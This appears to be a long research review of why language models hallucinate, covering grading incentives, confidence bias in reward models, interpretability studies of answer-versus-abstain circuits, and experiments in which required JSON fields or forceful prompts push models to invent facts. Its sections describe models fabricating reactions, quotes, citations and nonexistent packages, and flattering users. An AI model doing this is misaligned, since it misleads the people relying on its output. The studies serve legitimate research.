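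In one altered problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard and erases one, and the rest have an average of 35 and 7/17. In the original problem, the numbers start at 1, so the erased number must be 7. The altered version leaves out the starting number, so the numbers could also run from 27 to 44 with 37 erased. A model trained in the usual way assumed there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

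The drop on factual questions is the most relevant result because the training used only maths. It suggests that a habit of always answering can spread from one subject to another, which the benchmark argument depends on.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned the point. Qwen2.5-7B's refusals rose from 1% to 81% on the word problems and from 1% to 94% on the factual questions. The smallest model hardly improved on the maths sets and needed a larger share of unanswerable problems. Accuracy on ordinary maths usually fell by five points or less, but two models lost eight and ten points on a set of 40 contest problems.

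This is good evidence that rewards can change how often a model abstains, but it doesn't show that right-or-wrong grading is always harmful. Shi and colleagues used such grading throughout and changed whether the training included questions for which "I don't know" was the right answer. The training rewarded models for spotting these faulty questions, but refusing an answerable problem still earned nothing, even if the model couldn't solve it.

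All five sets of answerable questions were also about maths or physics, so a model that had learned to refuse nearly every trivia question would have looked just as good on the factual set. When Shi and colleagues reviewed 300 of the problems o3-mini had altered, about 13% failed. Still, the initial drop in refusals doesn't depend on those problems, since it also appeared in the two sets that people had labelled.

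Other studies of reinforcement learning support the basic finding. *KARL* (2026) reports that right-or-wrong rewards improve accuracy but "entirely suppress abstention". In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), models trained with such rewards were worse calibrated than those trained with any of the alternatives. The obvious fix is to reward abstaining separately, as *TruthRL* (2025) does, but *Beyond Binary Rewards* points out that a model that learns to abstain on difficult questions may stop attempting them and so never learn to solve them.

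### Raters who prefer confident answers

To use people's preferences in post-training, developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Its scores then serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. If raters dislike admissions of doubt, the chatbot will learn to leave them out.

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) looked for bias in how raters judged expressions of certainty and uncertainty, using four datasets of preferred and rejected texts. Hedges such as "I think it's" appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in the rejected texts, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters thus had a small bias against hedging but no bias towards emphatic certainty.

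A reward model trained on these datasets had a much stronger bias. On questions about capital cities, it gave plain wording an average score of 4.03, emphatic wording 0.82 and hedged wording −1.86. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found a similar bias when identical answers were given different confidence scores. Reward models consistently preferred the version with the higher stated confidence, even for answers the dataset marked as worse.

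The chatbots seem to have learned the bias. In the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families, base models hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases, while the versions trained on human preferences did the opposite. A model can also seem certain just by leaving out "I think". In an experiment with 25 people, also from *Relying on the Unreliable*, participants trusted plain statements about 90% of the time, roughly as often as emphatic ones.

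However, these studies are about how answers are worded, including hedged answers, and don't show how raters treat a plain "I don't know". *The Polite Liar* (2025) claims that raters penalise refusals as well as admitted uncertainty, but it doesn't measure this. Preference training has also reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, according to research reviewed in OpenAI's preprint.

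Developers also use AI models as raters, and not all of them share the human bias. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. Among pairs of similar length, the preferred responses contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. By contrast, *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that two Llama models gave low marks to job-interview answers with tentative phrases like "I try to". Those answers were also short and rather vague, so they are weak evidence of a bias against uncertainty. The effect of this route probably depends a lot on who or what does the rating.

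### How much the grading explains

The proof shows how a model would answer if it always maximized its score, but not how many hallucinations the scoring causes. In a talk on OpenAI's preprint, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version added experiments, but these changed the instructions given to already trained models, not the grading used to train them. OpenAI concedes in its summary of the research that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

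The strong version of the explanation, in which benchmarks keep models guessing as if they were always taking an exam, is also hard to reconcile with the decline in hallucination. Rates fell substantially while most leading benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. Developers evidently respond to other pressures too, such as customers' complaints about false answers. A model can also learn to guess in exams without guessing everywhere. GPT-5-mini abstained on 63% of the SimpleQA questions by default and on under 2% when told to guess.

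Abbott rejected this explanation in *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, writing "I don't buy it". Grading can't explain every false answer. If a model has learned a falsehood and gives it a high probability, it will state the falsehood under almost any scoring rule. The incentive to guess matters when the model gives its answer a lower probability.

The evidence best supports the modest claim that guessing starts in pretraining and right-or-wrong grading makes the habit harder to remove. Reinforcement learning on such grades can also make it worse.

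### Changes in scoring since 2025

OpenAI wants mainstream benchmarks to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. So far, the clearest changes have been additional measures alongside those benchmarks. AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for each wrong answer, as does a net score in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, which Kalai and colleagues cite. OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't quantify the differences.

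Google DeepMind has also introduced a reliability test, Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. The top model, from a rival company, scored 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The test is a useful check on careless errors, but models have little reason to abstain on easy questions, so the score is weak evidence of what they do when they don't know the answer.

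## How a model decides between answering and abstaining

As GPT-5-mini's SimpleQA results showed, the same network can either abstain or guess. How it chooses affects whether reflection can help. If the network has an internal signal that distinguishes missing facts from remembered ones, but still answers when a fact is missing, reflection might help it act on that signal. Without such a signal, reflection has no information to use.

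### Layers, attention heads and activations

A language model's network is a stack of layers. For each token of the text, the network keeps a long list of numbers, called activations, and each layer adds its results to these numbers. Within a layer, attention heads move information between tokens, for example from a person's name to the end of a question, and multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs, process the information at a single token. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's list to give every possible next token a score, called a logit, which the software converts into a probability.

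A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that appear with one recognisable thing, such as the names of sports. They can strengthen or weaken a feature while the model runs and see whether the model's answer changes.

### The default "can't answer" signal

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs that contains 30 million features, traced how those features influenced each other on a given prompt, and tested their conclusions on the original model.

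Haiku doesn't recognise the name Michael Batkin. When the researchers gave it the start of a sentence about the sport Batkin plays, it continued with "Pickleball", much as a base model would. When they asked in a chat which sport he plays, it apologised and said it had no definitive record of such a person.

In the chat version, features related to sports pushed towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology. Features that respond to any chat prompt activate this group, so it seems to be on by default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen it further.

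Michael Jordan's name instead activates "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group, and Haiku replies "Basketball". When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan prompt, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

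This mechanism can fail when a model recognises a name but hasn't learned the fact in question. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a prominent AI researcher, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. It abstained when asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and when the researchers suppressed them enough, the model abstained for him too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes this as a misfire in which the familiar name switches off the default "don't know" signal and the model then makes up something plausible. This may help explain invented references, which the statistics of rare facts don't account for.

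The evidence is good for these few prompts but doesn't show how often such misfires cause hallucinations. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. Some interventions also failed, such as strengthening the "unknown name" features, which didn't make Haiku abstain on the Jordan question. The interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the natural activations. The researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

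### Familiar names in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in smaller open models. They asked two versions of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers then looked for features that were active on many known names and few unknown ones, or the reverse. The features that best separated the two groups were in the middle layers and did so for all four subjects. One was active for the film *12 Angry Men*, and another for the non-existent *20 Angry Men*.

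To test whether these features affect abstention, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction, $d$, to the activations, $x$:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha d.$$

Adding the "unknown" feature to the smaller Gemma model's activations made it abstain on nearly every question about an unknown name, and it also declined to give LeBron James's birthplace. Adding the "known" feature made it invent a date of birth for Wilson Brown, a made-up player. Steering with random features served as a control for these tests. The added quantity was about twice the size of the activations, so the tests show what the features can do rather than what they normally do. Removing the "unknown" direction from the model's weights is a better test, and it greatly reduced abstentions.

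Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, and the same features controlled abstention in the chat version. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the signal, and post-training seems to teach the model to abstain in response to it. That would explain how a base model can have a signal that a name is unfamiliar and still invent a birthday. The signal also has little effect on what a model says about its own knowledge. When the researchers asked the smaller Gemma model whether it was sure it knew an unknown name, it leaned towards "yes".

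Later work supports the distinction between recognising a name and knowing the facts. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) found that Bielik, a Polish language model, had an internal signal of familiarity that was separate from the reliability of its factual answers. Two Gemma 4 models showed the same pattern.

Fame alone doesn't predict whether a model will make something up, though. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models on questions about scientists that had a right and a wrong candidate. The models hallucinated less when the wrong candidate was more famous. In one GPT setting, the rate fell from 13.5% to 8.2%. The paper instead attributes hallucinations to associations between a person and an attribute, such as a field or an award. Karpathy's supposed paper fits this explanation, since Karpathy is known for work in the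 same field.

A model can also invent facts about a name it has never seen. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked four models about made-up subjects, including the constellation of a star called Bolo-03459. The models invented answers much more often for some types of fact than for others. The paper's explanation is that, for some types, roughly the same mathematical operation gets from any subject to its answer. A model that has learned such an operation can apply it to an invented star as easily as to a real one.

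### Measuring the choice at the first token

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the choice between answering and abstaining just before the model writes its first token. They listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear" and the "I" of "I don't know". They counted all other tokens as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin for an input $x$ is

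$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}}(x) - z_{\text{abstain}}(x),$$

where $z_{\text{answer}}$ is the logit of the strongest answering token and $z_{\text{abstain}}$ is that of the strongest abstaining token. The model leans towards answering if the margin is positive and towards abstaining if it is negative. A margin of 2 makes the answering token $e^2$, or about 7, times as probable as the abstaining one.

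The researchers tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on three datasets, each with answerable and unanswerable questions. In KUQ, the unanswerable questions are ones nobody can answer, such as those about future events. In SQuAD 2.0, the unanswerable questions look plausible, but the supplied passage doesn't contain the answer. MuSiQue requires a model to combine several documents, and its unanswerable questions have one of those documents missing.

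The sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases. Most exceptions were replies that began like an answer but turned into an abstention. The margin tended to be lower on unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish them from answerable ones to some extent. But the margin was still zero or higher on 27% of unanswerable questions, with shares ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B.

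The models made the opposite error about as often. On average, the margin was negative for about 29% of the answerable questions, so a general bias towards answering can't be the whole explanation. The margin is a noisy signal, and requiring a higher one before the model answers would prevent some made-up answers but would also cause more unnecessary abstentions.

### One margin worked by hand

Because the layers all add to the same list of numbers, the margin can be split into contributions from individual attention heads and MLPs:

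$$\Delta(x) = \kappa(x) + \sum_k v_k(x).$$

Here $v_k$ is the contribution of component $k$, and $\kappa$ collects a few remaining terms. A positive contribution pushes towards answering, and a negative one towards abstaining.

One question in the KUQ dataset is whether simple tools, data sharing and patient engagement could improve the monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis. The dataset labels it unanswerable because it is an open research problem. Llama 3.2 3B answered "Yes". Nguyen and colleagues list the 20 main contributions from the components they identified as important, and the table groups these contributions by layer.

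| Layers | Towards answering | Towards abstaining | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–19 | +9.457 | −0.405 | +9.052 |
| 21–23 | +1.753 | −2.637 | +8.168 |
| 24–27 | +1.408 | −5.047 | +4.529 |
| Total | +12.618 | −8.089 | +4.529 |

The later layers push towards abstaining, but they reduce the total by only half. The rest of the network adds another 3.41, for a margin of 7.94. The strongest answering token is therefore about 2,800 times as probable as the strongest abstaining one. A single MLP in layer 19 contributes 8.27. If it were absent and nothing else changed, the margin would be −0.33 and the model would narrowly abstain. ("Yes" is a fairly reasonable answer to this question, so the example is better at showing the arithmetic than at showing a fabrication.)

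### Early commitment and late correction

To find the components that matter across many questions, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate an adjustable gate that could reduce its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they pushed all the gates toward open and, in a separate run, toward closed. The components whose gates resisted the push make up what they call the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains a median of 5.2% of a model's attention heads and MLPs.

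The timing resembles the example. The contributions favour answering through roughly the first 80% of the layers, whether the model ends up correctly abstaining or wrongly answering. After that, the total drops sharply when the model abstains. When it wrongly answers, the total keeps rising until about 90% of the way through the layers, then drops too little to make the model abstain. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe hallucination as "a control failure rather than a knowledge failure".

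The evidence for what each component does is more mixed. The researchers call some components "commitment-promoting" and others "abstention-promoting". Moderately strengthening the abstention-promoting ones reduced wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, as expected, but also raised wrong abstentions from 32% to about 42%. Removing the commitment-promoting ones switched 32% of all inputs from abstaining to answering and only 3% from answering to abstaining, although it should have made the models abstain more.

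The labels may be part of the problem, because they depend on whether a component adds more to the margin on answerable or on unanswerable questions, regardless of which way it pushes. A component that pushes towards abstaining only on unanswerable questions therefore counts as commitment-promoting. So the idea that one set of components builds commitment and another corrects it is too simple, even if the timing is right.

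Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small separate network to decide when to abstain, based on the contributions of 16 to 64 components in the circuit. It made the right choice on 81.4% of the test questions, 12.2 points better than the sign of the margin. A network of the same size that used randomly chosen components outside the circuit did no better than the margin, so the circuit contains useful information.

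About four-fifths of this gain came from fewer wrong abstentions, which fell from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. The share of unanswerable questions that the system would answer fell only from 30% to about 25%. Based on the published precision and recall figures, that share fell from about 35% to 8% on KUQ, changed little on SQuAD 2.0, and rose from about 12% to 26% on MuSiQue, where the models had abstained too often. The scoring treats any answer to an answerable question as the right choice, even if the answer is false. The added network is therefore better at deciding whether a question has an answer, but the study doesn't show that it would stop a model from making up a fact such as a birthday.

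The push towards answering may not be limited to factual questions. *H-Neurons* (2025) identified a small set of neurons (individual MLP units) whose activity predicts hallucinations. Strengthening them also made models more likely to accept false premises, flatter users and follow harmful instructions. The paper traces these neurons to pretraining. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) confirmed that such neurons predict hallucinations and affect accuracy as a group. But it found that the selection method picks out a few members of a larger set of related neurons, and that no neuron was selected for all three of its question sets.

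### Reasoning models on unsolvable problems

The ten models in the circuit study were small by current standards, although the added network also improved decisions in two models with 27 and 35 billion weights. A margin at the first token also has limited use for a reasoning model, because such a model may write thousands of tokens before its answer.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* looked for the signal during that reasoning. It tested five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion weights on maths problems altered to be unsolvable. The models were instructed to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, and they did so between 17% and 54% of the time on a test set of 284 such problems.

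In some of the failures, the model invented details. In one, it added a $9.99 handling charge that, according to the paper, the problem never mentioned. In others, the model never reached an answer. One problem used an operation, ⊗, without defining it, and the model kept returning to the missing definition until it ran out of tokens.

The researchers interrupted the reasoning at various points and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had kept repeating the same reasoning, it could correctly abstain at one of these points. A notable share of the models that later invented an answer could also do this. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using the models' activations. Its accuracy was above 80% for most models by the end of the reasoning. This is decent evidence that the models detect when a problem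 is unsolvable, but the classifier may partly be picking up doubts that the model has already written down.

When the classifier flagged a problem as unsolvable, the researchers inserted an instruction to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if anything was missing, and they let the model stop reasoning early. This raised abstention on the unsolvable problems to between 61% and 78% and lowered accuracy on the solvable ones by at most 2.5 points. Early stopping without the instruction made invented answers more common, raising them from 17% to 30% for Qwen3-8B. So a model may not abstain when it has to answer sooner, even if its activations indicate that the problem has no solution.

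### Unanswerable questions and unknown facts

A signal that a question is unanswerable may not help a model that never learned a private person's birthday, because that question has an answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested this on five open models with 2 to 14 billion weights. Wagner trained simple classifiers on the models' activations to tell apart questions a model answered correctly, questions it answered wrongly and questions that had no answer. The classifiers were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

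The classifiers scored 0.97 to 0.99 at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones, but only 0.59 to 0.88 at telling right answers from wrong ones, with better results for the larger models. A feature for uncertainty in *Do I Know This Entity?* scored 0.73 at separating a small Gemma model's right and wrong answers. The signal for unanswerable questions was almost the same whether the model went on to answer an answerable question correctly or wrongly, so it would give little warning that a model was about to invent someone's birthday.

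Even the near-perfect scores are partly an artefact of the dataset. A classifier given only the words of the questions scored 0.87, because the answerable and unanswerable questions came from different sources and used different vocabulary. The same weakness could explain why Nguyen and colleagues' added network did so much better on KUQ than on SQuAD 2.0, where the unanswerable questions resemble the answerable ones. Wagner also tested real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false premise. On these, the classifier given only the words scored 0.59 and the trained classifiers scored 0.69 to 0.73, so there was still a real signal, but a much weaker one.

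Models therefore make up answers to unanswerable questions partly because they fail to act on a signal already present in the network. This explanation is weaker for facts a model never learned. An unfamiliar name often produces a usable signal, but a familiar name can suppress it, and the signals that an answer will be wrong are only moderately reliable.

A reflection step also has to access the signal through text, which may be harder than reading it from the activations. When Wagner prompted a model to check the premises of questions, the model challenged 57% of the sound premises. The share of challenges that were justified tripled when the model received the same instruction only after a classifier on the activations detected a likely false premise.

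## How the form of a request can force an invented answer

Even when a network detects that evidence is missing, the user finds out only if the answer can indicate this, and a required format may not allow it. Answers that another program will read usually use JSON, a text format that pairs each named field with a value. The developer writes a schema that lists the fields, marks which are required and sets what each accepts, such as free text or one value from a fixed list.

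### One question in three formats

Usman designed PhantomFill to isolate the effect of the form. Its main test uses 40 constructed social media posts on subjects such as health, finance and parenting. Each post comes with counts, for example 12,400 likes and 870 replies, but without the text of any reply. The model has to describe how people are reacting, and any specific description is an invention because the counts don't contain one. The post and the question stay the same while the format of the answer changes:

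- In prose, the model writes two to four sentences and can simply say that it has no replies to go on.
- In the form with escape values, every field accepts either "insufficient_evidence" or null, which is JSON's empty value.
- In the form with required fields, the model must pick a sentiment from a closed list, name a minimum number of themes and give a representative reaction. There is no escape value.

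A program scores the forms, and a language model judges the prose. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained an invented reaction. Each figure comes from 40 answers, except that Opus filled in each form 53 times.

| Model | Prose | Form with escape values | Required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98 | 90 | 90 |
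| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55 | 58 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65 | 92 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88 | 60 | 100 |
| Phi-4 14B | 92 | 98 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.2 3B (each) | 100 | 100 | 100 |

GPT-5.5 shows the effect most clearly. When answering in prose, it invented a reaction once in 40 attempts. With required fields, it did so every time, for instance reporting that opinion was "mixed" and listing three themes from replies it had never seen. It could evidently detect that the evidence was missing, because it never invented anything when the form had escape values. The samples are small, but the 95% confidence intervals are 0–13% for prose and 91–100% for required fields, so chance can't explain the gap. GPT-5.5 ran at high reasoning effort, which did not prevent the inventions.

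Ten of the 13 models invented a reaction every time when the fields were required, but for most of them the form made little difference. The nine open models already invented one in 91% of their prose answers on average, so the rate had little room to rise. Sonnet invented reactions at least 90% of the time in all three formats. Haiku invented one in more than half of its prose answers, but in all 40 of its answers with required fields, it explained why it couldn't fill them in honestly. Usman's opening claim that "the form itself causes hallucination" fits GPT-5.5 very well but doesn't fit Haiku at all.

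Escape values mainly helped the models that needed them least. GPT-5.5 used them every time and Opus in 91% of trials. Eight of the nine open models still invented a reaction in at least 92% of trials. The ninth, Gemma 4 26B, used an escape value in 40% of trials and so invented less than it did in prose. This pattern is roughly what one would expect, since an escape value doesn't help a model notice that the evidence is missing.

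### Why closed lists invite invention

A second test used 20 support tickets for untranscribed calls, which list only details such as the priority and the number of earlier contacts. GPT-5.5 invented nothing in prose or with escape values, and something in every form with required fields. One of its forms would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "customer_sentiment": "frustrated",
  "main_complaints": ["not stated"],
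  "representative_quote": "no quote available"
}
```

Usman reports the first and last values, while the middle one is only an illustration. GPT-5.5 invented the sentiment in all 20 forms, a complaint in three and a quote in none. (According to the paper's summary, the model quoted customers it never heard, but these counts include no invented quotes on the tickets.) The counts differ because free text can hold any sentence, including one that says there is no quote, while the sentiment field accepts only a feeling from a closed list.

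The model had some basis for answering "frustrated", since it had read that the ticket was high priority and that the customer had made contact three times before. A human clerk might well have guessed the same, which makes this a milder kind of invention than a fake quote. But the database that receives the form stores "frustrated" the same way whether the model guessed it or the customer said it.

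Some software goes further than asking for a valid form and enforces it while the model writes. At each step, it sets the probability of every token that would break the schema to zero and scales up the rest. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens and $p(t)$ is the probability the model gave to token $t$, the new probability is

$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)} \quad \text{for } t \text{ in } A.$$

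Suppose a model gives 90% to a token that begins an abstention, 6% to "frustrated", 3% to "calm" and 1% to "pleased". If the form allows only the three feelings, their probabilities become 60%, 30% and 10%. The completed form will most likely contain "frustrated", and nothing in it will show that the model gave abstaining a 90% probability.

Companies sell this enforcement as a convenience. In *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, OpenAI promises that the output will never omit a required field or contain a value outside a closed list. Refusals for safety reasons are an exception, and software can detect them. A missing transcript isn't a safety matter, so the developer has to include an option for it in the form.

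Developers discuss this problem in *Structured output generating meaningless data*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. One reply attributes default answers such as 1970 to the lack of any user message or task in the request. It recommends a schema that lets the model either fill in the normal form or use a separate one to report insufficient information. In PhantomFill, the model instead has to choose escape values field by field. Nobody in the thread measured whether the separate form works better.

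A valid form is also a poor sign that the values are right. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that even models whose output followed the schema more than 97% of the time got 17% to 31% of the individual values wrong.

### Enforcing the form

In the main test, Usman only asked the models to follow the schema, so they could still break it, as Haiku did. In another test, Usman enforced the schema on five open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Without escape values, they invented reactions in 98–100% of trials. With "insufficient_evidence" and null among the permitted values, all five did so every time.

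The sentiment, themes and representative reaction fields held the substance of the answer. The models never used an escape value in these three fields in 203 trials (the paper's table adds up to 200). They used one 12 times in the fourth field, level of controversy. A typical form gave the sentiment as "positive", listed three themes, quoted a reaction that nobody wrote and then reported insufficient evidence of controversy.

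The test shows that the models could produce the escape value, at least in that field. Usman concludes that they avoid it when using it would mean not giving an answer. That is a lot to conclude from 12 cases, nine of which came from a single model, Qwen 2.5 7B. These five models had also invented a reaction in 82–100% of their prose answers, so there is little sign that they noticed the replies were missing. It would be more interesting to enforce a schema with escape values on a model like GPT-5.5, which does notice missing replies.

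### When the form overrides an instruction

Developers often try to prevent invention with an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's message. Usman tried one that forbade the model to infer sentiment and told it to say explicitly when there was no reaction data. In an earlier version of the task, the instruction cut invention in prose from 39% to 4%.

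When fields were required, the instruction made no difference to GPT-5.5, Llama 3.1 8B or the two Gemma 4 models. With the instruction, Phi-4 wrote null in every field, so its rate of invented answers fell from 100% to 0%. Opus mostly avoided invention with or without the instruction. Ten trials per model are enough to show that the form can override an instruction, but not how often it does. A company that relies on such an instruction could lose its protection by switching from prose to JSON, even though the output would look tidier.

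### What an honest refusal costs

A program that expects JSON can't use an explanation in prose. It may crash, discard the answer or ask the model to try again. Usman calls this the "refusal tax". Haiku gave an explanation instead of JSON in all 40 trials with required fields, and Opus did so in 39 of 53. On the posts, only GPT-5.5 with escape values avoided both inventing answers and breaking the required format.

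An honest refusal stops the system, while an invented answer such as "frustrated" passes through without an error message, so developers have a reason to prefer the less honest model. Right-or-wrong grading creates a similar incentive.

On the support tickets, all three Claude models invented nothing. Haiku and Sonnet refused in prose every time. Opus returned valid JSON in its own format, with a status of "insufficient_data" and a reason. This still broke the required form, but a program could be written to recognise it. When the tickets included a transcript, GPT-5.5 and all three Claude models filled in every field correctly, so the Claude models had refused because the evidence was missing, not because they were asked to fill in a form.

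Sonnet's results show that a model's behavior on one test may be a poor guide to its behavior on another. Sonnet refused to describe a customer it hadn't heard in all 20 trials, but it described a crowd it hadn't seen in 90% of trials. Usman suggests that safety training may lead the model to treat putting words in one person's mouth as more harmful than summing up a crowd. The ticket form also required a quote, which may have made the missing evidence more obvious.

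Models face the same choice when they operate other software, for example to book a flight, by filling in the parameters of a "tool". If a parameter is missing, they have a reason to stop and ask. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models by leaving out some of the information a tool needed. Accuracy fell more than with any other change to the requests, because the models tended to make up the missing value rather than hold off on calling the tool.

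Another of their examples is a request for Argentinian restaurants within 2.8 kilometres of Kumbo, a town in Cameroon, using a tool that accepts only coordinates. The sample answer gives a latitude and longitude to four decimal places, but the point is about 260 kilometres from Kumbo. A model answering in prose could have correctly written "near Kumbo".

### Settled work and casual questions

The wording of a request can also push a model to answer, even when it is free to write anything. For *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some asked for a mathematically impossible algorithm, and others named a software package that does not exist. Across 17 open models, 54% of the responses contained invented code or claims and 31% were refusals. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 requests that could be met, so they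 weren't generally cautious.

One request began "I'm on a deadline" and asked how to use dotenv-vault-lite, a JavaScript package that doesn't exist. DeepSeek-V3.2 supplied an installation command, several options and a security tip. Sixteen of the 17 models failed on this request. Such inventions are dangerous because an attacker can register the made-up name and wait for developers to install the package.

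The researchers put each request into one of ten standard framings. The table shows six of them.

| Framing | Requests | Invention rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An example for internal documentation | 23 | 64% | 52–76% |
| Part of modernising a service | 26 | 63% | 51–75% |
| A request from a tech lead | 29 | 56% | 47–65% |
| Work on a deadline | 24 | 52% | 42–62% |
| A casual "quick question" | 30 | 44% | 33–54% |
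| Someone learning the language | 32 | 43% | 32–53% |

Models invented answers most often when the request sounded like work that had already been decided on, and least often when it sounded like a question. Requests that cited a deadline or a superior's instructions fell in between. Dasu and colleagues infer that social pressure matters less than whether the task sounds already approved. This is plausible, because a request for documentation assumes the package exists, while a question makes it easier for the model to say that it doesn't.

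The evidence for this is only moderate, because each request appeared in just one framing. The 64% and the 44% therefore come from different requests, and the choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, compared with 15% for the choice of model. The order of the framings stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request. Even so, the 21-point gap between documentation and the two kinds of question has a 95% interval of 8 to 34 points. Giving every request all ten framings would have settled this more efficiently than adding models.

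### Demands for brevity and for citations

Instructions to be brief can have a similar effect. Le Jeune and colleagues used 876 prompts based largely on satirical articles. About half included an instruction to be brief, such as to answer "in a few words". One question asks which country plans to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party wins the election. An example of a bad answer names Italy and describes a secret agreement between the two governments.

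The instructions to be brief significantly worsened the results of 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. The researchers suggest that a short answer leaves no room to explain what is wrong with the question. But their scoring would have accepted "no such plan exists", which is also short, so brevity didn't rule out a good answer as a closed list does. It seems to have made the models more likely to accept the question as it stood. None of the 17 models had a separate reasoning stage, so the result may not apply to models that think before giving a brief answer.

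Ten of the 17 models were also significantly worse, by up to 15%, at rejecting false claims when the user sounded sure of them. Dutta, Patil and Bajaj likewise found, in *Knowledge After Collapse* (2026), that the wording of a user's false correction affects how readily models accept it.

Asking for more detail can also lead a model to make things up, particularly if it has to support the detail with sources. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) started conversations with 950 questions about law, research, medicine and programming. A second model played the user and asked two follow-up questions. Every question included an instruction to cite sources for factual claims. The researchers checked whether each source existed and supported the claim, but for programming they looked for made-up packages and functions instead.

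Without web search, 39% of the claims that Claude Opus 4.5 made about research questions had a faulty reference, and 84% contained something the source didn't support. Web search reduced these figures to 7% and 30%. So a model may remember that a paper exists, or find it online, and still invent the paper's contents. This fits the account of rare facts in pretraining, since few web pages repeat the details of a paper's results.

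In the domains with citations, error rates also rose as the conversation went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, which suggests the models were building on their own mistakes. In programming, the rate fell in later turns because conversations tended to narrow from building something to fixing one function, which left less to make up.

However, these rates don't show how much the demand for citations contributed, because Fan and colleagues had no comparison without it. Their measure also counts a true claim as a hallucination if its citation fails. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, the models abstained much more often than they did in the long answers, but those questions differed in content as well as form. A fair test would ask the same questions with and without the instruction to cite.

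### More forceful prompts to vision models

In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models invent more when pressed harder for an answer. They used three open models that can read images, each with 7 or 8 billion weights. They generated 600 images in which the requested detail was missing or illegible, such as a blurred name badge or a clock without hands, and wrote five prompts of increasing force for each. For a badge, the first prompt asks whether the name is clearly visible, the second asks the model to "please attempt" to transcribe it, and the fifth orders the model to provide it "without refusal, explanation, or deviation".

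Invention rose sharply from the first prompt to the second in all three models. It later fell in each model, from the second prompt to the third in Qwen3-VL, from the third to the fourth in Qwen2-VL and only at the fifth in MiniCPM-V. In one example, a model read an illegible badge as "NATL GEOGRAPHIC" at the third prompt and "NATURAL" at the fourth. At the fifth, it declined to disclose the name, citing privacy. The researchers count this as a success because the model invented no name, although it wrongly implied that there was one to protect.

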